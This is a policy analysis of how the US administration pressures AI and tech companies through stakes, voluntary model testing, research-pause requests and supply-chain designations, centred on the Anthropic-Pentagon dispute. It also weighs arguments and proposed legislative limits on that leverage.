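On 7 August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past investments in Chinese companies. The two met four days later. Tan kept his job, and on 22 August Intel agreed to sell the government about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, all of it from grants that Intel had already won but not yet received.

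Trump said Tan had come to the meeting hoping to keep his job, which suggests that the personal threat played a part. Intel also had commercial reasons to agree. It got $5.7 billion within about a week, without first having to meet the milestones attached to the grants. The government also promised to vote with Intel's board on most questions, which left it with less control than a 10% shareholder might expect. But Intel warned investors that the stake could hurt its sales abroad.

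### Testing before release

Frontier developers have agreed to let the government test their models before release, although no law requires it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar ones with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and it can test them in classified settings.

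The prospect of a stricter rule may have pushed the companies to sign. The three agreements were announced a day after news reports that the administration was considering requiring developers to clear new models with the government, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The timing is weak evidence of a threat, because lawyers are unlikely to have negotiated three agreements overnight, though the companies may have heard about the proposal before reporters did. The companies also had their own reasons to sign. Government testers have access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, and a developer would rather learn about a dangerous ability before release than after.

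The pressure on Meta was more visible. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House publicly called on the company in June 2026 to submit its models for review. OpenAI, Google and others were already taking part by then, which made Meta's absence conspicuous.

In September, after a meeting with Trump, six companies including Meta signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which calls for independent audits and strong internal controls. The commitment is only morally binding, as the title of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* indicates. The administration got these promises quickly, as it did with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, because it asked for ones it could not enforce.

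### The cryptography request

In late 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on breaking cryptography and to limit later work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had themselves warned the government of their unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. Private talks had been going on since the summer. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. VandeHei did not know whether every company had paused.

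On 5 December the two companies issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a request to pause or say that they had paused. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which reads like a polite objection to a pause. Three days later the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026).

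Nobody has reported that the NSA threatened the companies. It may not have needed to, because the Commerce Department had shown in June that it could force Anthropic to take its newest models offline within hours. But the companies also had good reasons to be careful with these findings, since anyone who stole them could attack banks and the companies' own systems. If OpenAI and Anthropic would have restricted the research anyway, the request changed little.

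### Why companies give in

Even a company that is certain to win in court may do better to accept an illegal demand. Suppose an official is holding up a one-gigawatt data centre, the delay costs the company $5 billion a year, and a judge would take three months to order the official to stop. The company would lose about $1.25 billion while it waited, and the Administrative Procedure Act would not let it recover the money. It would therefore save money by accepting any demand that costs less than that. A company that might lose the case has even more reason to accept.

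Resisting government pressure costs a company less when courts act quickly. Judge Lin blocked most of the measures against Anthropic 17 days after it sued. A 17-day delay would cost the data centre in this example about $230 million, so an official could extract far less.

Winning in court may not reassure investors or customers. Anthropic told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could damage its reputation however the lawsuits end (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic also cited the June export controls and warned that the government could take similar action again (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

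The forecasting project FutureSearch estimated that the controls lowered the chance of Anthropic's planned share sale happening before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. It expected the delay to come mainly from regulators' questions about a new kind of risk, rather than from investors losing interest. FutureSearch made this forecast before Commerce lifted the controls, so it reflects an outsider's judgment of the risk rather than the controls' actual effect.

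A frontier developer also has to keep dealing with the same administration. It may need an export licence one month and a merger approval the next, and it can't know whether suing one department will affect how another treats it. Fortune (2026) reported that some people saw Commerce's June controls as further punishment for Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Even if they were wrong about the motive, they could still have concluded that resisting the government is risky.

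A company has more to lose by refusing the government's terms when a competitor will accept them. Because OpenAI was ready to sign, Anthropic's refusal didn't deprive the military of AI for long. Law firms faced similar incentives in 2025, and some made deals with the White House.

### What companies can use in return

A supplier that the government cannot replace has leverage over the government too. In June 2025 Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts during a public quarrel. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to take astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. The administration reviewed SpaceX's contracts, and the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had found most of them too important to cancel.

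AI developers are easier for the government to replace than SpaceX. Only a few companies make the most capable models, but an agency can move many tasks from one company's model to another's without building anything. By mid-June 2026, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). That was quick, but up to a third still depended on a supplier that Hegseth had called a security risk more than three months earlier. The government's dependence on Anthropic gave the company some time, but the Pentagon has since reduced that dependence through agreements with other developers.

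Suppliers would have much more bargaining power if they all refused the same term. But an agreement among competitors to refuse could violate antitrust law, as it did when lawyers jointly held out for higher pay in *Superior Court Trial Lawyers*. Suppliers can lawfully object together when an agency asks for comments, which is how they got the General Services Administration to drop its ban on refusals.

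Developers also have leverage because they hold information the government needs. The NSA learned of the cryptographic weaknesses because the companies reported them. If officials punished developers for such reports, the next one might come later or contain less. Withholding a finding would put other people's security at serious risk, so this leverage is more useful as an argument for good relations than as a threat.

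Public opinion can reward a company for resisting government pressure. The Pentagon dispute won Anthropic support from AI safety advocates and critics of Trump, and helped Claude briefly reach the top of Apple's US App Store, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). That popularity would matter much less to a defence contractor deciding whether to keep using Claude. In 1962, public anger worked against the steel companies.

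A lawsuit can also embarrass officials before it is decided. Anthropic's case revealed Michael's memo and his email saying that the two sides were close to a deal. An official who expects a judge to read such documents has a reason to ask for less, or to ask by phone instead of in writing.

### Pressure that leaves no record

These episodes are public because a company resisted, somebody spoke to a reporter or a President wanted credit, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. Suppose the public learns of ten requests, of which companies granted six, but officials quietly made another forty. The true rate could be anywhere from 12%, if companies declined all forty and officials let the matter drop, to 92%, if companies granted them all.

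Some evidence suggests that much of the pressure on AI companies is hidden. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", which he does not name. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) pointed out that Trump's June order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release. A company that held back a model would therefore have done so at officials' request or on its own judgment, and an outsider who saw only a later release date could not tell which.

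Even the rules of the voluntary system have been hard to see. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its framework for testing models, but did not disclose the text, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still had not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Secrecy may be justified for tests that reveal how to misuse a model, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether officials ask for more than the framework allows.

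Even a full list of officials' requests would miss some of their influence, because a developer that expects trouble may change a usage policy, delay a model or drop a merger before anyone in government asks.

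## Should the government use these levers to shape AI?

Nearly everyone in this debate thinks the government should set conditions when it buys AI. They disagree about whether officials should use permits and contracts to change what a company does for its other customers, and about who should decide how the military uses a model.

### Faster than legislation

Eyre's *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, a Vanderbilt University paper from the Biden years, cites a 1941 order by President Franklin Roosevelt as a precedent for using contracts to make the AI industry more competitive. The order told agencies to put a clause in every new defence contract forbidding the contractor to discriminate by race, creed, colour or national origin. Congress did not pass a general ban on job discrimination until 1964.

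Eyre would have agencies buy from more than one cloud provider and refuse to pay "egress fees", which providers charge for moving data elsewhere. Providers would have to keep government data separate and could not use it to train their own models. These terms mostly protect the agency as a customer, since a supplier can charge more once a customer can't leave.

Eyre also proposes a nondiscrimination rule that would bar a cloud provider from favouring its own AI products over those of other companies that rent its computers. Eyre accepts that this would govern the provider's business model more than the product it sells to the agency, but argues that it would stop the government getting a worse deal than the provider's own AI teams. That is a good reason to make the provider treat the government fairly, but a weaker reason to make it treat every start-up fairly, which is a job for antitrust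 law.

An official can quickly write such a rule into one contract, but it binds only the company that wins that contract. The President can order every agency to use the rule, though courts disagree about how far that power goes. Officials can also amend the government's main purchasing regulation after asking for public comments, which is slower but lets other people object. Leverage is therefore fast largely because it skips the steps that make a rule legitimate.

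The think tank IFP has proposed a similar bargain for permits, in which the government would help AI data centres get built faster if their owners met strict security standards. The condition fits the government's interests closely, because a foreign spy who steals a model's weights has stolen the model. The government also knows more about foreign spies than developers do, so both sides could gain. But states issue most of the permits, which limits what federal officials can offer. A bargain made by executive order also may not last long. Trump revoked Biden's order on data centre sites after six months.

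### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department*, argues that officials accountable to the public, rather than "profit-seeking corporations", should set the terms of war. In his view, a supplier that can withhold or alter a model the military depends on creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. But he accepts that the government can't end a court's review just by invoking national security.

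Some people who have run the military disagree with him. Former defence secretary Leon Panetta and a group of retired senior officers filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein accepts part of Thayer's argument. In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026), he imagines a different president in 2029 whose supplier, xAI, refuses to let its model help with asylum claims or civil rights enforcement. He argues that this president should be free to drop xAI, so the Pentagon should be free to drop Anthropic. But he doesn't take the principle further, because he thinks a company should also be free to refuse the work. He wrote this a week before Hegseth announced the designation. He has since filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and the author note to *Anthropic Designated as a Supply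 Chain Risk* (Wittes and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists him as a member of the company's technical staff.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, also thinks the Pentagon has a point. In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, he distinguishes technical limits from policy limits. A manufacturer can reasonably say that its jet is not certified above a certain altitude, but it would be strange for it to forbid the air force to fly the jet any higher. Ball thinks the military should probably refuse policy limits. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was at least partly technical, since the company said Claude was not yet reliable enough, but its limit on mass surveillance was mostly a policy.

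Ball also warns against assuming that government control is the same as democratic control, and that assumption is the main weakness in Thayer's argument. Voters chose the President, but neither they nor Congress approved the "any lawful use" term, and Congress has set few rules on what the military may do with AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says Congress should decide questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons. If public accountability is what matters, Congress has a better claim to decide them than either Hegseth or Amodei.

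### Bargaining with one company at a time

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, calls the present system "regulation by contract". A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and the public may never see all of it. OpenAI negotiated its Pentagon agreement in a few days. Tillipman points out that even the revised wording bars only "intentional" domestic surveillance, so it may not cover information about Americans that a model produces as a by-product of another task. Congress might have written the same loophole into law, but outsiders could have noticed it before it took effect.

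Contractual limits are also hard to enforce in time to prevent a violation. If the Pentagon crossed one and OpenAI's safety software didn't block the use, OpenAI could only complain afterwards or stop supplying the model, and it might not be able to stop. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep using it until a replacement was ready.

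Critics also fear that officials will reward loyalty rather than safety. The evidence for this is mixed, because the Pentagon had an ordinary reason to prefer suppliers that accepted its terms. It is clearer that this kind of bargaining favours the supplier with the fewest restrictions. Altman told OpenAI's staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want".

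The philosopher Michael Gregory describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in *From oversight to coercion*, a June 2026 essay in the Miami Herald. Safeguards might survive if every developer kept them, but each fears that a competitor will drop them and take the contract. Gregory argues that the government maintains this dilemma on purpose, though competition alone can create one.

He overstates the money at stake when he writes that one Pentagon AI contract can be worth billions of dollars. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with frontier developers were far smaller. OpenAI kept some of its limits and still got a deal. The fear of exclusion is probably a stronger incentive than the contract.

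Gregory warns more broadly that a government can redefine safety to mean state control of a system rather than protection of the public. The first draft of the General Services Administration's AI clause banned refusals based on a developer's policies, while the final version makes suppliers report weakened safety guardrails, which shows how easily one tool can serve opposite aims. A future administration could reverse the clause again without asking Congress. Gregory's warning also applies to statutes, but a President would usually need Congress to amend a safety statute before using it against safeguards.

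### Three replies

Supporters of leverage can argue that waiting for Congress means having no rules. Ball, who opposed the designation, observes that people who want a policy soon no longer treat passing a law as "Plan A". He sees this as a sign of political decay, but it also describes their options fairly. This argument is strongest for temporary conditions that address urgent risks, such as the theft of model weights. It is weaker for surveillance, because there the government is seeking more freedom for itself and can continue under existing law while Congress debates.

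They can also say that some conditions are public and apply to everyone. The General Services Administration, for example, took comments on its clause and rewrote it twice, and the result covers all suppliers in the same position. This addresses most of Tillipman's complaint about secrecy and unequal treatment, but not her complaint that purchasing officials are settling questions meant for legislators.

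The third reply is that every buyer sets terms. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) agrees that restrictions on a technology's use are common, and that a buyer who dislikes them can find another seller, as the Pentagon did. But Hegseth did more than change suppliers. Ball calls his order to contractors an attempt at "corporate murder", and suggests three things the Pentagon could have done instead:

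1. cancel Anthropic's contract and say publicly that it would not accept policy limits;
2. advise its contractors not to accept such limits from their own suppliers;
3. write a purchasing rule against them for AI in classified systems, with a deadline for suppliers to waive any they already had.

The second and third steps would have dealt with the presence of Claude in other companies' products, which the D.C. Circuit's majority gave as a reason for excluding Anthropic. They would have taken longer, and Anthropic would have lost its classified military work, but it could have kept its restrictions and its other customers.

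### Narrowing the supply chain laws

Officials had rarely used these laws before 2026. Rozenshtein found only one earlier exclusion order under the 2018 Act, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* argues that Congress meant such powers to be used against foreign adversaries. It also reports that former defence and intelligence officials asked Congress to investigate.

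Congress could limit both laws to hidden or hostile acts, which is how Judge Henderson read the 2018 Act in her dissent. Hegseth then could not have excluded Anthropic for restrictions it had openly negotiated. But an honest supplier can still be a risk, for example if it openly reserves the right to switch off a product during a battle. The Pentagon would have to respond by refusing to buy from that supplier and telling contractors not to use its product in military work.

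Representative George Whitesides took a different approach in June 2026 with an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Armed Services Committee, 2026). It would keep the definition of supply chain risk but limit the reasons for which the Pentagon may exclude a domestic company under section 3252. The Pentagon could not exclude a company for refusing to waive or renegotiate a contract right, or for rejecting terms that an official proposed. It would have to give the company an unclassified summary of its reasons and 30 days to respond, and record its evidence, the alternatives it considered and why they would not work.

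In an imminent emergency, the Pentagon could act first and explain within three days, but it still could not exclude a company for refusing its terms.

The Pentagon defeated Anthropic's free speech claim in the D.C. Circuit because the judges found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Under the Whitesides amendment, that finding would have made an exclusion illegal. But the amendment changes only section 3252, so Hegseth could still have excluded Anthropic under the 2018 Act. Congress would have to amend both laws to close that gap.

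The amendment would delay the government by a month in most cases and create some awkward paperwork, but the government could still buy from someone else.

Representative Sam Liccardo proposed a broader ban, an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would have stopped any federal agency from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology. It failed in committee, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. One objection was that Congress had not yet worked out its approach to AI and should not "jam" an answer into an amendment.

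### The 2027 defence bill

The committee put the Whitesides amendment in a package with dozens of others. It probably adopted the whole package, because the Alliance for American Manufacturing found another item from the package in the bill the committee approved. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill and a Senate committee had approved a different one (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

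*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compared the two versions in July. Some of their provisions would limit the Pentagon's leverage, and others would increase it.

| Provision | Version | Likely effect on leverage |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon may not disrupt a contractor's progress payments without evidence or lawbreaking | House | Less: officials could not easily withhold money to win an argument |
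| The Pentagon may ban certain AI platforms and remove them from its systems | House | More: another way to exclude a developer |
| The Pentagon must buy AI models and cloud services competitively and avoid depending on one supplier | Senate | Less over any one bidder, which gets a fair chance; more in bargaining, because the Pentagon can switch |
| The Pentagon must report "other transaction" agreements publicly, as it does other contracts | Senate | Less: outsiders could see more of its deals |
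| The Pentagon may penalise defence contractors over share buybacks and dividends | Senate | More: it would reach a company's financial choices |

The third of these would put much of what Eyre wanted from contracts into a statute.

A compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on 8 December. The next day Myers (2026), in *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law*, wrote that the draft tries to rein in Hegseth in several ways. Provisions often disappear in these negotiations, and the Whitesides amendment will bind the Pentagon only if the final law includes it.

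### Reasons, purposes and deadlines

Congress could also require officials to explain their decisions. *10 U.S.C. § 3252* lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses about its reasons "notwithstanding any other provision of law". If Michael had needed to give Anthropic a summary of his reasons before the designation, the company could have corrected his mistake about its access to Claude before customers began to leave.

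A wider disclosure rule could cover any promise a company makes in return for a permit, licence or settlement. It would have made HPE's investment plan public during its merger case without state lawyers having to uncover it. But there are good reasons to keep some bargains secret. If OpenAI and Anthropic agree to restrict research that could break encryption, publishing the details might help an attacker. Officials could report those agreements to a congressional committee instead, although the public would then have to trust the committee.

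Another restraint would require each condition to be related to the purpose of the power used to impose it. The Army Corps of Engineers already follows such a rule for wetlands permits, and Congress could extend it to other permits and to export licences. Nvidia's payment of a share of its China revenue would fail the test. The government would also lose some useful bargains. It could still ask a company leasing land at a nuclear laboratory to protect its model weights, but it might not be able to ask for cheaper AI for schools. Officials can easily come up with a connection between a condition and a power's purpose, so the rule would work only if judges examined those connections seriously.

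Faster court review would help companies that can't wait long for a ruling. A guaranteed ruling within two weeks might have persuaded Equinor to sue over Empire Wind rather than negotiate, and would have roughly halved the stoppage at Revolution Wind. But rushed judges may defer more to the government, particularly on classified evidence, and other cases would have to wait. Faster review also wouldn't help a company with a losing case. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to reject Anthropic's challenge, and might just have rejected it sooner if it had moved faster.
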